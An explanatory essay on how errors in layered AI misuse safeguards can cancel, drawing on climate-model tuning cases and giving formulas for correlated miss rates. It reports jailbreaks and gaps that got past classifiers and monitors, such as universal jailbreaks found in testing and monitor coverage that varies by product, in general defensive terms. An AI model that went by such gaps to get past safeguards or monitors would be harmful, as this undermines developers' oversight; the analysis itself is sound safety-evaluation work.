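# Compensating errors in layered AI safeguards, and what fixing one layer exposes

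## What a layered safeguard is and how errors can cancel

A layered safeguard is a stack of separate checks, or layers, around one AI system, in which a later check can stop what an earlier one lets through. Developers of large language models use these stacks to keep their systems from helping with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and other serious harm. The idea predates AI, and safety engineers call it defense in depth. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that it suits AI in particular because nobody understands the inner workings of a trained neural network well enough to vouch for it, so engineers surround it with guards, preferably simpler ones. In the stacks that protect today's chatbots, however, most of the guards are also trained networks, and they make mistakes too.

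It is hard to see how those mistakes combine by examining one layer at a time. Two layers may fail on the same requests, in which case the second adds little protection. Their errors may also cancel, as climate modellers have long known errors in their simulations can do. The stack then performs better than its individual layers would suggest, and repairing one of them makes it perform worse.

### One request through a stack

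*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. An input classifier checks every request and rejects the harmful ones. The remaining requests go to the assistant, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests. A separate output classifier then examines the request and the answer together. Users who keep sending suspicious requests lose their accounts, and a human reviews the worst incidents.

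Deployed stacks are more complicated than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards around a model the company released that September. Suppose a user asks this model to help troubleshoot an experiment with a respiratory virus. Such help is "dual-use", meaning that it could contribute to medicine or to a weapon, and OpenAI restricts it for ordinary users.

A fast topical classifier, the closest equivalent to a request filter, scans the messages in every conversation and checks only whether they concern one of two sensitive areas (biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity). If they do, the content goes to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which classifies the response using a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The reasoner can clear content that the classifier flags by mistake, but it never examines a conversation that the classifier fails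 to flag, so missed flags are much more serious than mistaken ones.

The next layer is the model's own refusal. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can use context that a filter on single messages lacks. But it can still comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusal training, or refuse a student's innocent question. OpenAI measures this layer with the others switched off. On its biology test, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe prompts and 97.0% of the dual-use ones, and wrongly refused 2.2% of the benign ones.

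For higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses further classifiers that monitor the model's activations while it writes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce each word. When their pattern looks dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Together with the safety reasoner, these classifiers serve as an output classifier. They can catch an answer that reveals more than the question seemed to ask for. They are less effective when the harm lies outside the conversation, and OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools.

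A monitor runs in parallel with the model and examines its written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by deleting data unasked. The virus question would probably not trigger the monitor, because there the problem is the user. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Its coverage also varies by product, so two users who send the same words through different products may face different safeguards. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to one of its programming interfaces, and for some requests on another, it can raise an alert but cannot intervene.

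Human reviewers are the last layer. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to manual review. Even a reviewer who never misjudges a case will miss the ones that no earlier layer escalated.

### Misses and false alarms

Each of these layers can make two kinds of error. A miss lets through a harmful request, output or action, while a false alarm blocks or flags a harmless one. Harm reaches the world through a joint miss, when every layer lets the same harmful case through.

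Joint misses occur even in well-defended systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the preceding family of models, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cybersecurity testing. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many forbidden requests, and the institute often developed one within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact policy wording and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to close these gaps before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

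A miss rate applies only to a particular layer and set of cases. The GPT-6 Astra model on its own responded safely to 99.8% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts. OpenAI also reports that when SecureBio, an independent evaluator, ran its own benchmark on a safeguarded configuration of the same model, the system refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two tests used different prompts and different standards for judging them, so the figures do not conflict, but multiplying them would not give a meaningful result.

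### Four situations that look alike

How many harmful requests get through depends on how the layers' errors relate, so it can't be worked out from the layers' miss rates alone, even when those rates are measured on the same set of cases. Four situations are easy to confuse.

Layers can miss the same cases. In the GPT-5.6 card's cybersecurity results, the monitoring system caught 74.9% of harmful test cases when it checked prompts, 79.8% when it checked the model's generations, and 80.6% overall. The card does not define "overall", but it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flags it. If so, and if all three figures come from the same cases, the generation check missed 202 of every 1,000 cases, and the prompt check caught only 8 of those. If the two checks had failed independently, the prompt check would have caught about 150 of them. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 stack as a whole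 "more than the sum of its parts", but these two checks together seem to catch little more than the generation check alone.

Layers can also miss different cases, which is what a designer hopes for. If two layers each miss a tenth of the harmful requests but never the same ones, no harmful request gets past both. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", meaning to make their failures less alike. Separate training is a reason to expect different misses, but only measurement can show that it produced them. On the same reading as before, the biology figures for GPT-5.6 (87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generations, 94.8% overall) suggest partial overlap, with the prompt check catching about half of what the generation check missed.

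A third possibility is that one layer's false alarms hide another layer's misses. An overcautious filter blocks many harmless requests, and with them some harmful ones that it can't really recognise. Those harmful requests never reach the next layer, so that layer's weakness does little damage. These are compensating errors, meaning errors in two or more parts that cancel, so that the whole looks right although the parts are wrong.

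Finally, a weak layer can go unnoticed when another layer, which may be working correctly, always acts first. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, gives a recent example. One of its benchmarks tests whether a model will help get genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. With production safeguards on, the system blocked 100% of these requests. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of them, whereas previous pre-release models had refused them all. In some of the remaining cases, the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and continued to help. This lowers the direct risk, but SecureBio points out that the same help could transfer to harmful inputs.

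A test of the full stack could not have revealed the collapse in the model's refusals, because the classifiers correctly blocked those requests and the total score was perfect before and after. The collapse still matters because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. SecureBio reported the problem before release, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every benchmark request with the classifiers off.

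### The crude filter

The third situation is the least intuitive, so here is an invented example. A system receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A crude filter blocks 900 of the harmful requests and 2,700 of the 9,000 harmless ones. The next layer catches 60% of the harmful requests that reach it. The developer then replaces the crude filter with a more precise one, which blocks 750 harmful requests and only 270 harmless ones, and leaves the next layer unchanged.

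| | Crude filter | Precise filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, of 1,000 | 900 | 750 |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 9,000 | 2,700 | 270 |
| Accuracy of the filter | 72% | 94.8% |
| Harmful requests that reach the next layer | 100 | 250 |
| Harmful requests that the next layer catches | 60 | 150 |
| Joint misses | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all requests that the filter treats correctly. The crude filter blocks 900 harmful requests and passes 6,300 harmless ones, so it is right on 7,200 in 10,000. The precise filter blocks 750 and passes 8,730, so it is right on 9,480. By this measure the precise filter is far better, and most users would agree, but two and a half times as many harmful requests now get through the whole stack.

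Accuracy goes up because harmless requests make up nine tenths of the traffic. The new filter raises 2,430 fewer false alarms and misses 150 more harmful requests, and accuracy gives each of those errors the same weight. Suppose the crude filter blocked any message containing certain laboratory terms, and the precise filter blocks a subset of those messages. The change then lets through 2,580 more requests, about one in seventeen of them harmful. The crude filter had blocked those 150 harmful requests because they contained the same terms as thousands of harmless questions, not because it could tell they were dangerous.

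That excess blocking was undesigned protection, meaning harm prevented by a layer's error or side effect that no one intended or recorded as a safeguard. It compensated for a second layer that misses 40% of what it receives. With the crude filter in place, the stack stopped 96% of harmful requests and the second layer looked adequate. The precise filter lets 250 harmful requests through to the second layer, which would have to catch 210 of them, or 84%, to keep the number that get past both layers at 40.

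The example favors the new design by assuming that the second layer does as well on the newly released requests as on the old ones. If those 150 requests are the subtly worded kind, and the second layer catches only 40% of them, joint misses rise to 130. Replacing the crude filter let more harmful requests past both layers, which a test of the filter alone could not show. That does not mean the developer should have kept the crude filter, which turned away three in ten harmless requests.

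Real layers shift in this direction. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, the model's wrongful refusals on OpenAI's benign biology prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while its unsafe responses to severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. These rates don't show whether more harm got through the stack, because OpenAI added the activation classifiers in the same release.

Excess blocking can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and flagged requests sent to a less capable model. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users and accepted it as a safety margin. In August it introduced a more precise classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, after checking that the new version would still generally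 trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. Because the company had recorded the margin as a safeguard, people could examine the decision to narrow it. A narrower classifier still leaves more for the layers behind it to catch, and testing the classifier alone does not measure how well those layers perform.

The same dependence is milder when the developer knows about the patch. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models responded worse in some respects to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's chat service claude.ai, had largely dealt with this. Anyone who later edits that prompt can find out what problem it corrects, whereas the developer with the crude filter had no record of what the filter was compensating for.

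That developer needed to answer three questions before making the switch. The first is how much the layers overlap, which determines how many of the 150 released requests the second layer would have caught. The second is which layers are stopping attacks. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 give a partial answer. Its best automatically discovered jailbreak solved 83.0% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking off and 10.0% with blocking on, which later fixes reduced to zero. Nearly all the protection against that attack came from the blocking layers, and very little from the model's refusals. The third question is what a developer must show when a layer changes, usually within a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The precise filter's rise in accuracy from 72% to 94.8% was the wrong evidence for this purpose.

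## How correcting errors doubled a climate model's sensitivity to carbon dioxide

In October 2013 the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished correcting a set of programming errors in the atmospheric part of its climate model. Its modellers soon found that the corrected version was about twice as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the old one. The usual measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-term rise in global temperature after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The model's value rose from 3.5 kelvin (K; a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius) to about 7 K, far too high for the model to reproduce the warming of the past century. Like the developer who replaced the crude filter, the modellers had repaired one part and made the whole perform worse. They published a full account, which lets readers trace how errors in one part of the model hid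 a weakness in another.

### Parameterizations and tuning

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes and computes how air, water and heat move between them. In a global model the boxes are typically 25 to 300 km wide (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*). Most individual clouds are much smaller, so the model cannot compute them directly from the laws of motion. Modellers instead use a parameterization, a simplified formula or submodel that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from the averages the model computes for each box.

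The Max Planck Institute's atmosphere model, ECHAM, has a parameterization for cloud cover, which Mauritsen, Bader and colleagues (2019), in *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*, set out. Cloud begins to form in a box when the relative humidity η passes a threshold η_crit, and the cloudy fraction f of the box then grows with humidity:

f = 1 − √(1 − (η − η_crit) / (1 − η_crit))

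Raising the threshold from 70% to 75% reduces the cloud cover in a box at 85% relative humidity from about 29% to about 23%. The threshold represents how unevenly moisture is spread inside a box that may be 200 km wide, and observations constrain it only loosely. A full model contains many such values. Modellers choose them by tuning, or adjusting them until the model's output matches selected observations. They tune single parameterizations first, then whole components such as the atmosphere, and finally the complete model with atmosphere and ocean coupled.

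The main target is the radiation balance at the top of the atmosphere. The sun delivers a global average of about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²). Earth returns nearly all of this to space as reflected sunlight and infrared radiation, and the oceans absorb most of the rest, about 0.5 W/m². A model with the wrong balance drifts towards a climate hotter or colder than the real one. Hourdin and colleagues estimate that a change of 1 W/m² typically shifts the simulated global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K, which is comparable to all the warming since the start of the industrial era.

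Modellers usually make up the difference by adjusting clouds. On balance, clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m², but that figure is uncertain by several W/m², so a modeller can shift it by 1 W/m² without contradicting any observation. One common adjustment is to the speed at which ice crystals fall. Faster-falling crystals leave less ice cloud in the air, which lets more sunlight in and more infrared out.

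### One total, many combinations

The radiation balance is a single number, and many combinations of cloud settings produce it. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen and others at the institute compared three versions of their model with different but plausible tunings. This flexibility makes it easy to introduce compensating errors. If one formula makes clouds too reflective, a modeller can restore the balance by making clouds too scarce.

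*An investigation of microphysics and subgrid-scale variability in warm-rain clouds* (Takahashi, Lebsock and colleagues, 2017) used satellite observations to find errors of this kind in a model from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that simulates clouds in unusual detail. The model's low, warm clouds cover too little of the ocean, which should let in too much sunlight, but they are also much too thick, so they reflect close to the observed amount. The model also produces too little drizzle and too much heavy rain, and these errors offset each other so that average rainfall is about right.

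Modellers know that their tuning can compensate for errors without fixing them. The institute's 2012 paper, quoted in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part four* (2014), describes adjusting "a deficient representation of clouds, without necessarily aiming at improving the latter". Hourdin and colleagues report that some modellers avoid calling tuning "calibration" because they know that the adjusted values also make up for faults, often unknown, in the formulas.

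Cancelling errors do little damage while conditions stay the same, but they can do a lot when conditions change. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the warming ΔT that a gradual change in heating produces:

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here F is the forcing, the extra heating in W/m² from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from pollution particles. The deep ocean takes up κ W/m² for each degree of warming. The feedback parameter λ is negative, and its size is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to the size of λ, so halving λ doubles the sensitivity.

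Two invented models both have κ = 0.8. The first has λ = −1.2 and a forcing of 1.7 W/m², about the estimated value for 2003, so it warms by 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 K. The second has λ = −0.6, which makes it twice as sensitive, but its pollution particles cool the planet by an additional 0.5 W/m², so it warms by 1.2/1.4 = 0.86 K. These totals are too close to tell the models apart using the temperature record. If greenhouse heating then increases by 2 W/m² in both models and pollution stays the same, warming reaches 1.85 K in the first and 2.29 K in the second.

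### Errors that cancelled for years

The institute had used the uncorrected model, MPI-ESM, in the fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, an international exercise that supplies much of the evidence in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its modellers found the mistakes in the code for convection, clouds and turbulence only afterwards.

Three of the mistakes created or destroyed energy. The convection code let liquid water freeze in rising air without adding the heat that freezing releases, which removed about 1.6 W/m² from the atmosphere. When convective clouds passed their ice to the code for layered clouds, that code could relabel the ice as liquid without using up the heat needed to melt it, which added about 1.1 W/m². The turbulence code treated the heat capacity of water vapour inconsistently and added another 0.3 W/m². This error was small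 only because a second inconsistency in the same code offset almost all of a mismatch of about 8 W/m².

Taken separately, the three errors sum to −0.2 W/m², but in a simulation containing all of them the total was −0.03 W/m². Mauritsen and colleagues suggest that this small total is why nobody noticed the errors for many years. After the corrections the total was again −0.03 W/m², this time because the parts were close to zero and the short test run left a small residue. A check on the global energy budget would not have distinguished the old code from the new, much as a safeguarded model scored perfectly on SecureBio's benchmark both before and after its refusals collapsed.

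The errors were easier to see on a map, which showed the old code cooling the tropics and heating the mid-latitude storm tracks. They were also easier to see when researchers ran the model in climates very different from today's, where the energy errors grew to several W/m².

Another mistake affected cloud cover directly. The code formed a new cloud only when the air in the whole box was more than saturated, and then filled the box with cloud, so boxes tended to be either entirely clear or entirely overcast. Correcting this increased cloud cover by around 10% and reduced the net radiation at the top of the atmosphere by almost 15 W/m². Other changes offset part of this reduction, but the corrected model was still about 10 W/m² out of balance.

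The modellers knew at once that they would have to retune the model. The change in climate sensitivity was harder to notice, because sensitivity is the model's response to a change, which a simulation of the present climate does not show. They also had some reason not to worry about sensitivity, since the 2012 comparison had found that tuning affected it less than they had expected.

### Finding the cause overnight

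Measuring sensitivity properly is slow. Modellers first run the coupled model until it settles, which takes hundreds to thousands of simulated years and weeks to months of real time. They then abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide, simulate another 150 years, extrapolate to the final warming and halve the result.

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, describe the shortcut that the institute used, which other researchers had proposed in 1989. They ran the atmosphere model alone, once with observed sea surface temperatures and once with every sea surface 4 K warmer. The difference in the radiation balance, divided by the warming, gives an estimate of λ. They then scaled the known sensitivity of the old model:

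new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 K × (old λ / new λ)

The new λ was about half the old one, which gives a sensitivity of 7 K. Ten simulated years were more than enough to average out the weather, and the two simulations could run in parallel overnight. The method assumes that a relative change in λ carries over from the atmosphere alone to the full model, and that the direct heating effect of carbon dioxide stays the same. When the modellers checked the method on a later version of the model, it gave a sensitivity of nearly 5 K, and the full experiment gave 4.8 K.

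They traced the rise to low clouds over tropical oceans. These clouds mostly reflect sunlight, and in the corrected model they dissipated quickly as the sea warmed, so more sunlight reached the surface and warmed it further. Nearly all of the model's layered cloud in these regions was in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. Shallow convection, the gentle overturning that produces fair-weather cumulus, carries moisture out of that layer more strongly in a warmer climate, so the layer dried out and lost its clouds.

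The strength of this effect depended on an adjustable value, the rate at which rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the surrounding air. If mixing is weak, the rising air stays moist, climbs high and rains out much of its water. Stronger mixing leaves more moisture between about one and three kilometres up, where clouds can also form. Warming still removes cloud from the lowest layer but adds some above, so the net loss of reflection is smaller.

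In the released version of ECHAM before the corrections, this mixing rate was 0.0003 per metre, and the model had a sensitivity of 3.5 K. After the corrections, the model had a sensitivity of 7 K when mixing was weak. This suggests that the old errors had been hiding the effects of weak mixing, although Mauritsen and Roeckner do not attribute the doubling to any single correction. The near-cancellation of the three energy errors is well documented but does not by itself explain why the sensitivity doubled.

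### Keeping the corrections

The modellers estimated that the corrected version would warm roughly twice as much as the world had since the nineteenth century. They ruled out restoring the old code, which would have brought the sensitivity back down, because the corrections were "clearly desirable". They could have offset the warming with stronger cooling from pollution, but the model did not yet have the parameterization for it. Greater heat uptake by the ocean would also have helped, but the model's ocean already took up more heat than observations showed. They therefore set out to lower the sensitivity itself, aiming for 3 K, and discussed rejecting anything above 4 K.

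Mauritsen and Roeckner report that multiplying the mixing rate by ten removed most of the excess sensitivity without making the rest of the model worse. But the sensitivity rose again, to 4.8 K, when the team tuned the coupled model. The team found and changed the settings responsible, which left the model with sea ice that was too thin and too little rain on tropical land. Earlier in development, the team had dealt with those two problems by letting clouds of mixed ice and water persist longer and by suppressing cloud at higher levels, but both remedies now conflicted with the sensitivity target.

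The team found a compromise after discovering that low, flat sheets of cloud called stratocumulus also affected the sensitivity. A formula that produces more of this cloud where warm air sits above cool air let them meet all three aims. They had developed a similar formula for the earlier model but never used it, because it was ineffective until they corrected the mistake in the cloud-cover code.

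The finished model has a sensitivity of about 2.8 K and matches the observed warming since the nineteenth century very well. Mauritsen and colleagues warn against treating this match as a sign of quality, since they tuned the model to produce it. The model may also contain new compensating errors. For instance, to get more rain on tropical land, the team raised the humidity threshold for high clouds from 70% to 75%, although observations favour values below 70%. Because the goal was a lower overall sensitivity, Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks, which may differ from independent estimates.

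The modellers also examined what would have happened if they had left the sensitivity at 7 K and increased the cooling from pollution instead. In a simple two-layer model of the climate, a sensitivity of 7 K alone produced about 0.5 K too much warming. Increasing the peak pollution cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² offset this excess over the whole period, but it made the simulated climate too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. This happened because pollution cooling grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while greenhouse heating continued to rise.

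### A more realistic droplet and a less realistic century

The Max Planck errors were mistakes in code, but another well-studied case shows that an improvement can make a model's results worse even without a coding error. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, experimented with CM3, a model from the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). In CM3, a cloud begins to rain when the average radius of its droplets passes a threshold. They built two alternative versions with different thresholds and adjusted other uncertain cloud settings to restore the radiation balance. All three versions simulated nearly the same climate for 1981 to 2000 but very different histories of the twentieth century.

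| Version of CM3 | Droplet radius at which rain starts (micrometres) | Simulated twentieth-century warming |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | 0.57 °C |
| CM3 (standard) | 8.2 | 0.22 °C |
| CM3c | 10.6 | almost none |

The observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59 °C, so the version with the smallest threshold fits best. But Takahashi and colleagues put the threshold in real clouds at about 10 micrometres, close to the value in the version that hardly warms.

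The threshold affects how much air pollution cools the climate. Polluted clouds have more and smaller droplets. If rain starts only at a large radius, these clouds rain less, last longer and reflect more sunlight, which offsets warming from greenhouse gases. With a low threshold, polluted clouds rain almost as readily as clean ones, so the cooling is weaker. This cooling differed by as much as 1.2 W/m² between the versions.

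The paper's conclusion, reproduced in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part five* (2017), is only that the mismatch "might indicate the presence of compensating model errors". Suzuki, Golaz and colleagues (2014) compared the versions with satellite data in *Evaluating cloud parameterizations in a climate model with satellite observations* and wrote more definitely of compensating errors at a fundamental level in the model. If so, the unrealistically early rain was compensating for something else that made the pollution cooling too strong.

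Jing and Suzuki (2018), in *The Impact of Process-Based Warm Rain Constraints on the Aerosol Indirect Effect*, looked for that other error in a Japanese model, MIROC5.2. Its standard formula made clouds rain too easily. A replacement brought the rain much closer to satellite observations, but it raised the cooling caused by pollution's effect on clouds from 1.06 to 3.05 W/m², enough to offset much of the greenhouse warming of the last century. They suspected a feedback in which pollution suppresses rain, and less rain then washes fewer particles out of the air. When they switched off this feedback and kept the better rain formula, the cooling fell to 1.00 W/m². The model's handling of how rain removes particles is therefore a good candidate for the other error, though Jing and Suzuki also think that models lack small-scale processes that would make clouds less responsive to pollution. Much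 finer simulations by Seifert and colleagues, also quoted by Science of Doom, support that suspicion and indicate that large-scale models are "almost certain to overstate" the effect of pollution on clouds.

A modeller who corrects only the rain threshold would get a worse simulation of the twentieth century and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the new threshold was the mistake.

### What modellers tune to, and whether tuning slows progress

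Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in August and September 2014. All but one tuned their models, meaning they adjusted parameters to obtain desired properties. Net radiation at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and average surface temperature was one for 26%. The centres most often adjusted the parts of their models that represent clouds and convection. They were taking part in a meeting about tuning, so they may have been more favourable to it than other centres.

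Modellers disagreed about whether to use the warming of the twentieth century as a target when developing their models. Some 35% rated it very important or decisive, and 30% would not consider it at all. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, defended leaving it out, because many groups exclude trends over time from their tuning so that they can use them to test the finished model. It is hard to keep such a test independent of the tuning, because modellers already know the observed trends. They may stop adjusting a value that strongly affects the result once the match looks good, or choose to work on whichever part of the model seems to be spoiling it. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that the more sensitive models in one collection tended to have weaker total forcing, as compensation would produce. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

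Dietmar Dommenget of Monash University objects to tuning itself. He proposes flux correction instead, in *The development of climate models* (2016) and, with Michael Rezny, in *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models* (2018). A flux correction adds or removes set amounts of heat or water, usually at the sea surface, to keep the simulated climate close to the observed one, and it leaves the parameterizations unchanged. Dommenget and Rezny argue that tuning creates "artificial compensating error interactions between submodels", which hamper later development because each part comes to depend on the faults of the others. They say flux corrections avoid this, take fewer resources and are more transparent. The final phase of tuning a French model took more than three years, according to *The Tuning Strategy of IPSL-CM6A-LR* (2021).

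Flux corrections also cover up errors. The institute's 2012 paper, quoted in *Climate model tuning* (2013) on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, describes adjusting clouds as error compensation "just like adding flux-corrections". The advantage of a flux correction is that anyone can see how large it is and where it acts, just as anyone at Anthropic can look up which problem a line in the system prompt corrects. It is less certain whether flux corrections work better. Dommenget and Rezny tested both methods in a simple energy-balance model, and flux corrections did well in most respects but not all. Dommenget and Rezny call the work a pilot study for tests with full-scale models.

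Hourdin and colleagues agree with critics that tuning can hide fundamental problems, and that the more heavily a model is tuned, the harder it is to show that an improvement helps. Weather forecasters have known this for decades. But Hourdin and colleagues consider some compensation between errors "unavoidable and desirable" in current models. The radiation balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a W/m², and skipping some radiation calculations to save computing time, as modellers often do, causes errors of several W/m². No plausible improvement in the individual parts would produce the right balance without tuning. Hourdin and colleagues therefore ask modellers to keep every setting within the range that studies of the individual process support, and to document their targets and every time they had to push a value to its limit. They also recommend publishing versions of a model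 that differ only in tuning, as Golaz and colleagues had done.

This defence is persuasive on the need for tuning, but it implies that Dommenget is right about the drawback. The Max Planck team could keep its corrections because it was willing to retune the rest of the model and the overnight test made that practical. Without such a test, a team might well have blamed the corrections.

### How far the comparison with safeguards goes

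Like climate modellers, developers of layered safeguards tune many parts to match a few totals. They may adjust the thresholds of several classifiers until the stack passes an end-to-end test, which records only what the whole stack blocks or lets through. Passing that test is weak evidence about the separate layers, and a later drop in the score does not prove that the latest change was a mistake. The Max Planck team kept its corrections and adjusted other parts, but it had not released the corrected version. A safeguard developer who must choose between rolling back a change and retuning the other layers may already have a weakened stack in use.

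Errors in an energy budget can be positive or negative and are added together, so 1.6 W/m² too little in one process can offset 1.6 W/m² too much in another, even on the other side of the world. Misses and false alarms in a stack of safeguards, however, do not offset each other this way, because a false alarm on a student's question does nothing about a missed request from someone else. An error in one layer provides accidental protection only when it stops the same request that the other layers would have missed, as happened with the crude filter.

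Some measurements of a stack do add up like an energy budget, and they can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the stack blocks 1,000, but 400 of the blocked requests are harmless. Then 400 harmful requests have got through, yet the block rate looks perfect because the false alarms and misses cancel out in the total.

Climate models also have no attackers searching for the conditions in which they are most wrong, although rising carbon dioxide does push the atmosphere into conditions for which nobody tuned them. People who want to misuse an AI system search for its weaknesses and share what they find. The energy errors in ECHAM lasted for years partly because hardly anyone ran the model far from the present climate, whereas attackers have every reason to try unusual requests. The crude filter's accidental protection would fail as soon as one of them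 rephrased a request without the laboratory terms.

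## How to calculate what several layers miss together

A harmful request gets through a stack of safeguards only if every layer misses it, so the calculation starts by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Independent means that one layer is no more and no less likely to miss a request because the other has missed it. If the misses are not independent, the combined miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 10%.

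### The joint miss rate of two layers

The joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the cases that reach it. The crude filter, for instance, missed 10% of harmful requests and the next layer missed 40% of those, so 4% of harmful requests got past both. But the 40% can change whenever the filter does. The developer can learn more by running both layers on every harmful case, then measuring separately how often each one misses and how much their misses overlap.

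Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates. For each case, write down a 1 for a layer that misses it and a 0 for a layer that catches it. The average of a layer's scores is its miss rate. Multiplying the two layers' scores gives 1 only when both miss, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and therefore:

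joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance

The miss correlation φ is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. For scores of 0 and 1 with average p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two layers that each miss 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Miss correlation φ | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 1% |
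|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | impossible |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 0.44% |
| 1 (same misses) | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.43 is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports it as the median between pairs of AI models that judged the same actions by AI agents, under the stricter of two ways of counting misses. At that correlation, if each of two layers misses 10% of all harmful cases, the second misses 49% of the cases that get past the first. Assuming independence leads to a larger relative error when the layers are better. It understates the joint miss rate by a factor of about 5 when each layer misses 10%, and about 44 when each misses 1%.

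However correlated two layers' misses are, the rate at which both miss cannot exceed the smaller of their individual miss rates, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better layer. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same bound for pairs of redundant programs. If two layers each miss 10% of cases, they could both miss the same 10%, so a developer who knows only the miss rates cannot rule out that the second layer adds nothing.

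The bound also limits φ. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible correlation is:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

If one layer misses 1% and another misses 10%, the correlation between their misses can be at most about 0.30. At that maximum, the weaker layer misses everything the better layer misses, even though 0.30 looks modest.

### Why separately built layers fail together

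One way to try to avoid shared misses is to have different people build the layers without consulting each other. Software engineers proposed this in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

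Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work is not enough. Their model carries over to safeguards. Imagine all the layers that developers might build for some task, and pick two of them at random. The difficulty θ of a harmful case is the share of those possible layers that would miss it. For any one case the two picks are independent, so both layers miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all cases, which the symbol E stands for, gives:

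miss rate of one layer = E[θ]

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance of the difficulty, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from case to case. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all cases are equally difficult. In practice some cases are harder than others, so even separately built layers miss more cases together than they would if their misses were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, just as two layers check the same case, even though neither toss affects the other.

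Larger differences in difficulty matter much more. Suppose a fifth of harmful cases each defeat half of all possible layers, and the rest defeat none. The average miss rate is 10%, but the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5² = 5%, which corresponds to φ = 0.44. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives the model in a form that shows why. A case that one layer has missed is more likely to be a hard one, so the chance that the other layer misses it too rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], here from 10% to 0.1 + 0.4 = 50%.

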